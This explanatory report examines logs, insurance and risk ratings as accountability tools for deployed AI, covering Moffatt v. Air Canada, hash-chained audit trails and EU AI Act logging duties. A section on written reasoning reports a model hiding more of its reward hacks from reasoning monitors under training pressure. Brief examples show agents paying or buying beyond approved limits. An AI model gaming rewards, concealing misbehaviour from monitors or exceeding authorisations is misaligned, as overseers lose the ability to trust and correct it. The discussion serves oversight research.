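# Record keeping, insurance and public risk ratings as ways to hold deployed AI systems accountable

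## What accountability for a deployed AI system means, and what each instrument adds

An AI system is deployed once an organisation uses it in its own work or service, for instance to answer customers, sort job applications or steer a vehicle. It can then do harm, so someone has to be able to find out what it did, make the responsible party pay, and tell good systems from bad ones. Operational records, insurance and public risk ratings are instruments for doing so. The records are chiefly logs, which are lists of events that software writes automatically while it runs. Insurance shifts the cost of a loss to a company that is paid in advance to bear it. A public risk rating is a published grade or score that compares the risk of AI systems, or of the companies behind them. Aircraft have carried flight recorders for decades, most drivers have to buy insurance, and investors consult credit ratings,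 but the equivalents for AI are recent and patchy.

"Accountability" is a vague term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, auditor or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but researchers on algorithms have since adopted his model, including Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues in *Accountability Capture* (2025).

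Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens agrees with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only handing over information. He likewise denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

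Each instrument meets only part of this definition. Records support the explanation. Chappidi and colleagues divide them into records from a system, which show how it actually ran, and records about it, such as risk assessments and test results. An investigator usually needs both, to compare what should have happened with what did. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require logs for high-risk systems, but outsiders learn nothing from a log in a company's archive until the company has to produce it.

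A rating is a judgement, but the company often has no obligation to answer to the body that issues it. Whether the rating has consequences depends on the customers, investors or officials who read it. Bovens saw the same problem with the school inspection reports that Dutch and British inspectors had begun to put online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. A rating may therefore have some effect even when few people use it, but this needs to be tested case by case.

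Insurance is an awkward instrument of accountability because it softens the consequence for the actor by having someone else pay, although that money matters a great deal to the injured person. The actor bears part of the cost later through higher premiums. An insurer can also act as a forum before any harm occurs by questioning the applicant, setting conditions or refusing cover. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) includes pricing, entry standards and policy exclusions among the ways insurers could shape how companies use AI.

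### Why checks before release are not enough

A developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system, can test it thoroughly and still know little about how it will behave a year later. The developer may update the model. Customers may use it for tasks nobody considered during testing, as when a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to give advice on refunds. The world also changes, so the assumptions built into a model become outdated, a problem engineers call model drift.

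Harm can also arise from a system's interactions with things outside it. An AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with little human involvement) may search the web, run code and start other agents. In *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which reproduce protected material on a large scale. The user's request was lawful, and testing the first agent alone might not have revealed the problem. Physical systems can fail in a similar way. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues describe a self-driving car that crashes because a local garage's repair of a flat tyre threw off its sensors.

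NIST, the US standards agency, gives much the same reason for monitoring AI systems after deployment, namely that they vary and behave unpredictably. Its AI centre held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 to find out what hinders monitoring. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps, barriers and open questions, as well as repeated requests from practitioners for guidance on how to monitor systems.

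### Who has to answer, and under what law

Besides the developer, the parties include the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the user, who gives it instructions or relies on its answers. The injured person may be the user or an outsider with no contract and no say in how the system is used, such as a pedestrian whom an automated car fails to recognise. The system itself cannot be the defendant. Mukherjee and Chang explain that current law treats AI as property, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that expressly deny it legal personhood.

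The people and companies that could be held accountable can each blame another, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One response is to hold an organisation as a whole responsible for the result, without working out which employee did what. This helps within a single company, but it does not settle how a developer and a deployer should share the blame.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else, most often rests on negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care, and thereby caused damage. For AI, the hard part is usually establishing what a careful deployer would have done. Falco and colleagues suggest that a court might at first expect a self-driving car to have a human driver in the front seat, ready to take over, and later expect something else, such as up-to-date training data. Foreseeability is also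 a problem, because the more independently a system acts, the more easily a defendant can argue that nobody could have expected the particular harm.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The US restatement that Mukherjee and Chang cite applies to commercial sellers of "tangible personal property", which describes a car much better than a chatbot on a website. The EU's revised directive extends strict liability to software and AI systems from 9 December 2026, a date listed in *Future Proof The Authority Stack* by Agentinsured, a planned insurance registry for AI.

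### Insurance in outline

Suppose that each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure costing $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 per company, but each company loses either nothing or $500,000. The standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $500,000, or about $49,700. If the companies pool their losses and the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss shrinks by a factor of √1,000, to about $1,600. An insurer can then charge each company a premium of, say, $7,000 and expect to cover both claims and expenses.

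A company might pay $7,000 for full cover against an expected loss of $5,000 because the cover also removes uncertainty. Tomei and colleagues value an uncertain outcome with a standard formula, E(X) − λσ(X), which takes the expected result and subtracts a penalty for its spread. λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Full cover costs $2,000 more than the expected loss and removes a spread of $49,700, so it is worth buying for any company with a λ above roughly 0.04.

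All this depends on the companies' faults being independent of one another. If the 1,000 companies have built their products on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that supports many different products) and a single fault hits them all, the insurer owes $500 million but has collected only $7 million in premiums. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it is one reason every policy limits how much the insurer will pay. With a limit of $300,000, the company in the example must pay the remaining $200,000 itself, and if it cannot, the victim does not receive that part of the compensation.

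Two further problems come from what the insurer cannot see. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection occurs when the customers most likely to buy insurance are those with the highest risk. If half of the companies have a 0.5% chance of failure and the other half 1.5%, a $5,000 premium would cover the average loss, leaving expenses aside. But the lower-risk half expect to lose only $2,500 each and may drop out, leaving the insurer with companies that cost an average of $7,500 each. Logs and ratings could help if they are accurate enough for an insurer to tell which companies are riskier and whether they take the precautions they promised.

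Policies also differ in whose losses they cover. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, while liability insurance pays when someone else has a valid claim against the policyholder. Neither covers AI-related losses if the policy excludes AI. Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, are moving to exclude AI from standard corporate policies.

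### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small Canadian case shows how much ordinary law can achieve with a single good record. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply, bought two tickets, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The following February an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

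In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, meaning negligence involving careless and misleading statements. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

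Missing evidence cost Air Canada several points. It relied on the terms of its tariff but did not supply them, so that defence failed. It gave no evidence of the true bereavement fare, and the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped it, accepting the $380 each way that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. The award was $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, $812.02 in all. (The damages look ten dollars short. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, and the tribunal worked from $1,630.36.)

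The case has modest legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. It is a nearly complete example of accountability, with an actor, a forum, a judgement and a payment, but Air Canada explained little. It told the tribunal nothing about what kind of system the chatbot was, and no log from the chatbot appears in the decision. The customer could fill the gap with a screenshot only because the harmful output was a sentence on their own screen. If an agent silently cancelled a booking or rejected an application, the injured person would have no such screenshot.

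The decision doesn't mention an insurer either. An insurer covering the chatbot might have asked beforehand whether anyone checked its answers against the fare rules, but an airline would typically pay a sum like $812.02 without claiming on insurance. Moffatt also had no public rating to consult, though one might not have helped. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to trust the chatbot, and a poor rating could have given the airline an argument that it wasn't.

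### Two early designs

The idea of combining these instruments predates today's AI systems. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, expected software agents to book travel, manage power grids, and make mistakes that no court could trace. Courts look for a proximate cause, the one among many contributing causes that the law treats as responsible. Karnow argued that no such cause exists when many changing programs interact across a network.

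He proposed a "Turing Registry", a name borrowed from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Developers would submit an agent to the Registry, which would examine how much it could decide alone and how quickly it would shut itself down on a foreign network. The Registry would then set a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence and reach, and embed an encrypted certificate in the agent. Airlines and hotels would admit only certified agents, so developers would have to join even without a law requiring it. After an accident, the Registry would pay if a certified agent had been involved, without inquiring into fault.

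Karnow saw that people outside the network might go uncompensated and that the Registry might have to cap its payments. Worse, programs change and copy themselves, so the agent in an accident may no longer be the one that passed the examination. To address this, he proposed certifying the messages that agents send, each carrying a tag that the receiving computer checks. Even insurance that ignores fault therefore needs a record of which agents were involved. Under this design, victims get money quickly, but nobody has to explain the accident, and the developer is judged only at certification.

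The Registry remained a proposal. Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, accepts its central idea, that an agent's features should set its premium, but doubts that any insurer would cover every kind of AI under one scheme. Insurers price risks they know, so a workable registry would need categories for specific activities. Parts of the design have since reappeared. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register of AI agents whose top tier requires a surety bond, a financial guarantee for claims. In Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the founders of the AI Underwriting Company describe how they combine standards, periodic audits and insurance for agents. Their approach closely resembles Karnow's scheme, though they are describing a product they sell.

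Falco and colleagues, approaching the problem from safety engineering, proposed independent audits modelled on financial ones, with rules that a system either meets or fails. The group of twenty included a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. Auditors would look for a risk assessment done before deployment, an audit trail of the system's operation, and compliance with local law. To enforce the scheme, insurers would refuse to cover companies without assessments and continuous logs, courts would treat audits as part of reasonable care, and agencies would require audits. The scheme's weakness is its reliance on auditors, who Falco and colleagues say are not yet legally liable for false reports and are restrained mainly by reputation.

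Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five private certifiers in a pilot. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully shield them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers under such schemes, and it favors mandatory insurance instead. *Frontier AI auditing* finds that the most advanced AI systems still get less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance.

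The audit trail, modeled on the flight recorder, was the most concrete part of the 2021 proposal. Falco and colleagues acknowledged that robots and other AI systems had no standard specification for such a recorder and no settled process for investigating their accidents. What to record would depend on the industry. A medical device would log every keypress and sensor reading, while a trading system would keep some account of how the machine contributed to each decision.

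## What a useful log contains and how tampering is detected

A log entry begins with an event, such as a customer's question to a chatbot. Software records some facts about the event, seals the entry so that later changes can be detected, and stores it. An investigator may later retrieve the entry and try to interpret it. Each of these steps can lose information the investigator will need.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design for the whole process and explains it with an imaginary bank. The bank takes a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), trains it further on old customer-service transcripts, and lets it answer questions about mortgages. Human loan officers still make the lending decisions. Months after launch, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's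 own underwriters then found unsuitable. The bank has to find out which version of the model answered, what instructions it was running under, whether anyone had made an emergency change, and who had approved the release. Ojewale and colleagues think many organisations would have to piece this together from configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

In their design, small pieces of software called emitters write an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as when a training run ends, an engineer edits the instructions, a customer sends a question or a filter blocks an answer. Staff also make entries. When a committee approves a release or waives a normal check, they record the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. Entries share identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator can find every entry about the mortgage assistant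 and sort them by time. The trail therefore holds both kinds of record that Chappidi and colleagues distinguish, records from a system and records about it.

### What one entry has to hold

An investigator needs roughly the following fields to reconstruct a single decision. System instructions are the standing text a deployer gives a model before any user's message. A tool call is a model's request to run another program, such as a search or a payment.

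| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
| Model and version | Which system made the decision? |
| System instructions and settings | What had the deployer told the model to do, and how much could its answers vary? |
| Input | What did the user, or another program, ask for? |
| Retrieved documents | What did the system look up, and was it up to date? |
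| Tool calls and their results | What did the system do outside the conversation? |
| Output | What did the system tell the person or pass on? |
| Human approval or override | Who could have stopped it, and did they? |

In the Air Canada case, a log of the chatbot's output would only have duplicated Jake Moffatt's screenshot. A log of the documents the chatbot retrieved would have been more informative, because it could have shown whether the 90-day rule came from an outdated page or was invented. Moffatt didn't need that information to win, but the airline would have needed it to fix the fault or blame a supplier.

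Even an entry with most of these fields can leave out the reason for a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a bank's fraud filter that scores a transaction at 0.72. The bank reviews anything above 0.75, so the payment goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. An entry that records only "passed" is of little use to an investigator, who needs the score, the threshold, the rule that compared them and the grounds for setting the threshold at that level for that type of transaction. Solozobov argues that a log may hold enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the decision process was appropriate.

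Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question to the same version can produce different answers. The log has to keep the answer itself because replaying the question may not reproduce it.

Another weakness is that a log records whatever data the system received, including wrong data. Solozobov describes a transaction that should have scored 0.85 but scored 0.62 because a customer history table was out of date. Nobody reviewed the transaction, and its log entry looks the same as a harmless payment's. To find the error, someone would have to compare the logged inputs with the original source or wait for the fraud to be discovered.

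The last field in the table is the easiest to fill in with a meaningless entry. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose clinicians must check AI drafts of visit notes. If follow-up appointments start to go missing, the safety team will want to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits. The team can't learn that from a box marked "approved", and Solozobov concedes that no trace data can separate a real review from a ceremonial one. Logging the edits and how long the clinician had the draft open would at least give some indication of whether the review was real.

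Full records are expensive for a system that handles millions of requests. Solozobov's schema therefore has three levels: a few required fields for routine decisions, abbreviated entries for a sample of decisions, and complete entries where the stakes justify them. This is sensible, but the company has to guess in advance which decisions people will later dispute.

### Why an agent's trace is harder to assemble

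One log entry can describe a fraud score, but an AI agent takes many steps to complete a task, and the linked entries for those steps make up a trace. Suppose a company whose travel policy limits fares to €600 asks an agent to rebook a stranded employee. The agent hands the flight search, the policy check and the purchase to three separate agents. The search agent finds a seat for €900, the policy agent replies "allowed", and the payment agent buys a nonrefundable ticket.

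Each of the four logs is accurate, but none shows the whole mistake. The coordinating agent's log shows the request and the word "allowed". The payment agent's log shows a valid instruction and a successful purchase. Only the policy agent's log could show why it allowed €900, and the company may have no access to that log if an outside vendor runs the agent.

Solozobov describes such a task as a directed acyclic graph, a network of steps joined by one-way links that never loop back. Rebuilding the graph requires each entry to have an identifier for its own step, one for the step that triggered it, and one shared by all entries for the task. The purchase would then point back to the policy check, and the policy check to the original request. Time stamps alone are a poor substitute because the agents may run on machines whose clocks differ. Engineers have long used linked identifiers to trace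 faults in large websites. For accountability, Solozobov would also record what task one agent gave another, what limits applied, and which of those limits the second agent checked.

Solozobov compared agents with older software by rating four types of system on six groups of evidence, such as the context of a decision and any human override. Software that follows fixed rules produces five of the six by default, a mixture of rules and machine learning produces three, and a machine-learning model with a human reviewer produces one. Systems of several agents produce none in complete form without extra work, though Solozobov expects four to become partly available with the added links and delegation records. The scores are one researcher's judgements, made using that researcher's own schema, and are not based on measurements from real systems. The comparison doesn't cover simpler agents with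 a fixed set of tools.

The extra work depends on vendors' cooperation, because a company can instrument its own agents but can't force a vendor to reveal what happened behind a commercial interface. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the vendor keeps its log private but issues a signed reference to each relevant entry, along with the model version and a digital fingerprint of the contents. If a court later orders the vendor to produce the entry, an auditor can check that it is the same one. The vendor still has to agree to this before anything goes wrong, presumably in the contract.

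### Hash chaining

The digital fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a hash function calculates from any piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and a good function makes it practically impossible to find different data that produce that hash. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a common hash function with a 256-bit output.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

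h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and || joins the two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

A toy hash function shows the effect. It joins the previous hash to the amount in the entry, divides the result by 97, and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 00. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of $90, a clerk approves $40, and an AI agent pays out $90 anyway. Someone later changes the clerk's approval to $90 to hide the agent's mistake.

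| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer requests $90 | 0090 ÷ 97 | 90 | 0090 ÷ 97 | 90 |
| 2. Clerk approves $40 (altered to $90) | 9040 ÷ 97 | 19 | 9090 ÷ 97 | 69 |
| 3. Agent pays $90 | 1990 ÷ 97 | 50 | 6990 ÷ 97 | 06 |

Entry 3 still has the same content, but its hash has changed from 50 to 06 because the hash before it changed. In a longer log, every later hash would change too. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash of 19. (Real functions are vastly harder to fool. With only 97 possible values, a forger would soon find a different entry with the right remainder.)

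This catches a careless forger or an accidental edit, but the company that keeps the log can defeat it. SHA-256 involves no secret, so whoever controls the file can change entry 2, recalculate all the hashes after it, and store 69 and 06 in place of 19 and 50. The new chain is consistent, so the forgery comes to light only if someone outside the company, such as a customer, an insurer or a public time-stamping service, holds the old final hash of 50. A hash is easy to deposit with an outsider because it takes up almost no space and reveals almost nothing about the log. Ojewale and colleagues include such outside anchoring as an option. They also suggest digital signatures, which show who wrote each entry, although a company could sign its own forgery.

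A deposited hash protects only the entries made before the deposit. A company that deposits a hash every midnight can rewrite its log of a noon accident until that midnight. It can also delete entries from the end, because the first two entries of a three-entry chain are themselves a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but for the most recent entries this is true only if an outsider knows where the chain should end.

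Hashes cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the agent pays $90 while logging is switched off, the hash chain will still be intact, but the log won't include the payment. Evidence of it would have to come from another source, such as the bank that transferred the money. This is a good reason to compare logs across organisations and to read "tamper-evident" as applying only to recorded entries.

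To show that their design can work, Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library. It connects to common software for training and running models, lets compliance staff enter approvals by typing a command, and includes a verifier that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. They describe the extra load as modest but give no measurements of speed or storage. They have not tried the library with auditors or inside a company, and they leave to future research whether such a log would change anyone's behavior.

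The library protects privacy in a way that can weaken the evidence. For each exchange with a running model, it stores hashes of the question and the answer, with an optional short preview, and leaves the full text to more restricted logs. A customer who kept the exact words of a chatbot's answer could prove that they match the stored hash. But if the company deleted the full text and the customer kept nothing, nobody could recover the answer from its hash.

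### When a complete log doesn't answer the legal question

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a court or regulator may be unable to establish the fact that matters even if a company has logged every action, linked the entries and deposited its hashes with an outsider. The log must also assign events to legal categories, for example by marking a file as protected personal data, and record the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as whether one piece of text derived from another or whether a permission was valid at the time.

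Janssen's main example is a firm that must keep confidential information about a planned deal from its traders. Agent A may read the files in the deal room, and Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that A read a file, that B later sent a message, that both actions were permitted, and that no one has altered the entries. It does not show whether information from the file reached the desk, which is the legal question. To show that, the log would have to record that the file was confidential and the desk was a forbidden destination, and link the text of the message to the file through every step in between.

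This difficulty has a precise form in computer security. Under a strict definition called noninterference, the barrier holds if the messages to the desk would have been the same whatever the deal room had contained. Checking this requires comparing possible runs of the system, but a log describes only the run that took place. A practical substitute is taint tracking, in which the software labels confidential data and everything derived from them. An investigator can then check a single trace for labelled data in the wrong place. The label may get lost if a model summarises the file in its own words, or if an employee reads it on one screen and types it into another.

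Janssen describes three other gaps of this kind. A log may show that data left the company but not that they were protected, or that an agent used a permission but not that a manager had already revoked it. It may also show when a payment went through but not whether anyone had both the authority and the time to stop it. This last gap matters under the EU's AI Act because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems. Janssen claims that a company can't prove effective oversight with a log that doesn't record it, but not that the Act prescribes a particular log format.

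The argument is sound but comes close to being true by definition, because Janssen assumes a "bare" log without categories or relations and then shows that questions about them can't be answered from it. Its practical importance depends on how bare real logs are and how much a competent investigator can add from other sources. Someone who read the file and the message and found the same unusual figure in both would have a strong case without any labels. Janssen recognises that the criterion might prove trivial and has planned an experiment to test this. Three panels of experts would work on the same cases, one with a plain log, one with a log that also shows which data derived from which, and one with the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would fail. No results had appeared by the July 2026 version.

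The company applies the labels, so they may be wrong or self-serving, and a court may classify the data differently. The criterion also concerns only yes-or-no facts about particular events. It does not cover fairness or robustness, and meeting it would not establish whether a deployer had taken reasonable care. The practical advice is still good, because software can easily record at the time of the event that a file was confidential or a permission was still in force, and this may be impossible to reconstruct two years later.

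### Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it acted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a log can keep that text. It resembles the explanation that accountability requires under Bovens's definition. But the text is itself a model output, and it may differ from what determined the model's action.

A reward hack is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. These figures come from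 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. An investigator who could see only the reasoning would conclude that the behaviour had improved slightly, or dramatically if they only searched for suspicious words, when it had become worse.

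In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. That supports Google's view that the penalty caused the silence. But this was a small run, separate from any model that Google released, and the passage describes only one comparison, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for other models. The starting figure still matters because the model left one hack in nine unmentioned before the penalty had time to work.

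Cheng also cites the CoTControl benchmark, on which an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning. This result makes it harder to assume that the written reasoning is an unguarded record, though it doesn't show that the model used the ability to mislead anyone.

Recorded reasoning therefore gives an investigator a useful lead if a model writes that it is going to skip a required check, but the absence of such a statement proves little. Solozobov warns that models can also cite rules that had no influence on the result, and would accept a stated reason as evidence only where more mechanical evidence supports it. In the rebooking example, the policy agent might write that it had compared the fare with the limit. Its tool calls would show whether it ever opened the travel policy.

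Dragan and Popa cite the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Courts and regulators could unintentionally create a similar pressure. If embarrassing passages from logs kept turning up in lawsuits, developers would have an incentive to train their models to write blander ones. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the risk is a reason to judge a company mainly by what its system did.

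People can hold an AI system accountable without a reliable explanation of its motives. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability so that outsiders can assess a system nobody can fully explain, provided they have access to its documents, data and logs.

### Logging standards

Since Falco and colleagues noted the lack of a standard for AI flight recorders, the standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted one for AI system logs in general, ISO/IEC 24970. Voting on the draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reported on 5 June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had just reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it at that stage. The project entry from the German standards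 body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, already dates the international text 2026, but the German version it announces is based on a final European draft. A company that promises to follow 24970 may therefore be promising to follow a draft, so a contract should name the version.

According to StandICT.eu, the text covers what a logging system should be able to do, the requirements that apply to it, and an information model, which is a common description of what log entries contain and how they relate. Companies are meant to use the text alongside a risk management system.

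A second standard, EN 18229-1, is specific to Europe and at an earlier stage of development. BSI, the British standards body, issued it as a draft, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 28 May. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it refers to 24970 and covers the events that deployers need for monitoring, logging for checks after a product's release, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. It is intended for harmonisation under the AI Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

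The list of checks that Buscemi and colleagues compiled for the Act includes tamper-evident logs of a system's actions and decisions. They took that item from a manual for auditors, which suggests that tamper evidence comes more from professional practice than from the Act's wording. VDE reports that EN 18229-1 has companies use risk management to identify the appropriate events to log, so two deployers of similar systems could both comply yet keep logs that an insurer or rating body would struggle to compare.

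## Laws that require records, and what a missing record costs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the broadest legal duties to record what AI systems do, but as of December 2026 no company has to log anything under it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first logging duties a few days before they were to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were behind schedule, and lawmakers feared that keeping the original date would sharply raise the cost of complying.

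The duties cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the start date depends on the kind of system. Annex III lists sensitive uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Annex I covers AI systems that are products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A chatbot like Air Canada's belongs to neither group, so an airline in Europe could run one without keeping a log under these rules.

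### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, and support monitoring by both developer and deployer. Read literally, the article requires only that a system be able to log, so other provisions must ensure that someone keeps the logs. The developer also largely chooses which fields to record.

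The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police watch list. Such a system must record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Someone the police stopped because of a false match would have good evidence. These minimum requirements do not cover the input for searches without a match, so there may be nothing to examine if the system failed to recognise someone.

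Article 19 of the AI Act requires developers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers (AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission help site, *Article 26*). Other laws can change the period, especially data protection law, which generally favours deleting personal data once a company no longer needs it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

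Both articles apply only to logs under the company's own control. If a bank uses a credit-scoring system that runs on the developer's servers, the developer probably controls the logs and has to keep them. If the bank runs the system on its own computers, the bank has to keep them. But the supplier of the underlying foundation model may hold the part of the trace that would explain the score, and neither article clearly covers that supplier.

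In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with software and compliance staff at a bank. Their example is a hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that assembles the system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to prove it. The Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access, and the Omnibus made breaches of this requirement subject to fines. That should help a small developer negotiate with a large supplier, though the Act doesn't specify which log entries the agreement must cover.

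The law requires documents to be kept much longer than logs. Article 18, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 18*, requires developers to keep the technical documentation, the quality management files and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market. In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, these are records about the system. Logs are records from the system, and may be kept for only six months. A regulator who opens an investigation in the third year could therefore read how the system was supposed to work but find no record of what it did to a particular person.

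Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, developers must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, including, where relevant, data on how it interacts with other AI systems. Deployers may supply some of these data. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, but it did postpone the rules that make a system high-risk, so the article has little to apply to yet.

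The Act also requires reports of serious incidents. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, says Article 73 gives developers 15 days to report in ordinary cases, 10 days if someone dies, and 2 days for widespread or especially severe incidents. Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the developer immediately and then the authorities, although Secure Privacy treats reporting to authorities as the developer's job. A company that breaks its record-keeping duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

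### Systems the duties will miss

A high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, as long as the first was sold before that date. If a developer sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2030 without building in a log. This gives developers a reason to sell a first copy early. It will also cause arguments about which software updates are significant, because developers update software often. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

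By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the Act's corresponding duties there, including those in Articles 12, 18 and 19. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. By August 2028, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery regulation, including logging and the developer's duty to keep logs. Article 26 is not among the articles it must reflect, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine may have no equivalent duty to keep the logs it holds. Most of the Act already did not apply to cars and aircraft.

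### How a missing log can decide a claim for compensation

Fines under the AI Act go to the state, so an injured person needs a different law to get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends strict liability to software and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them.

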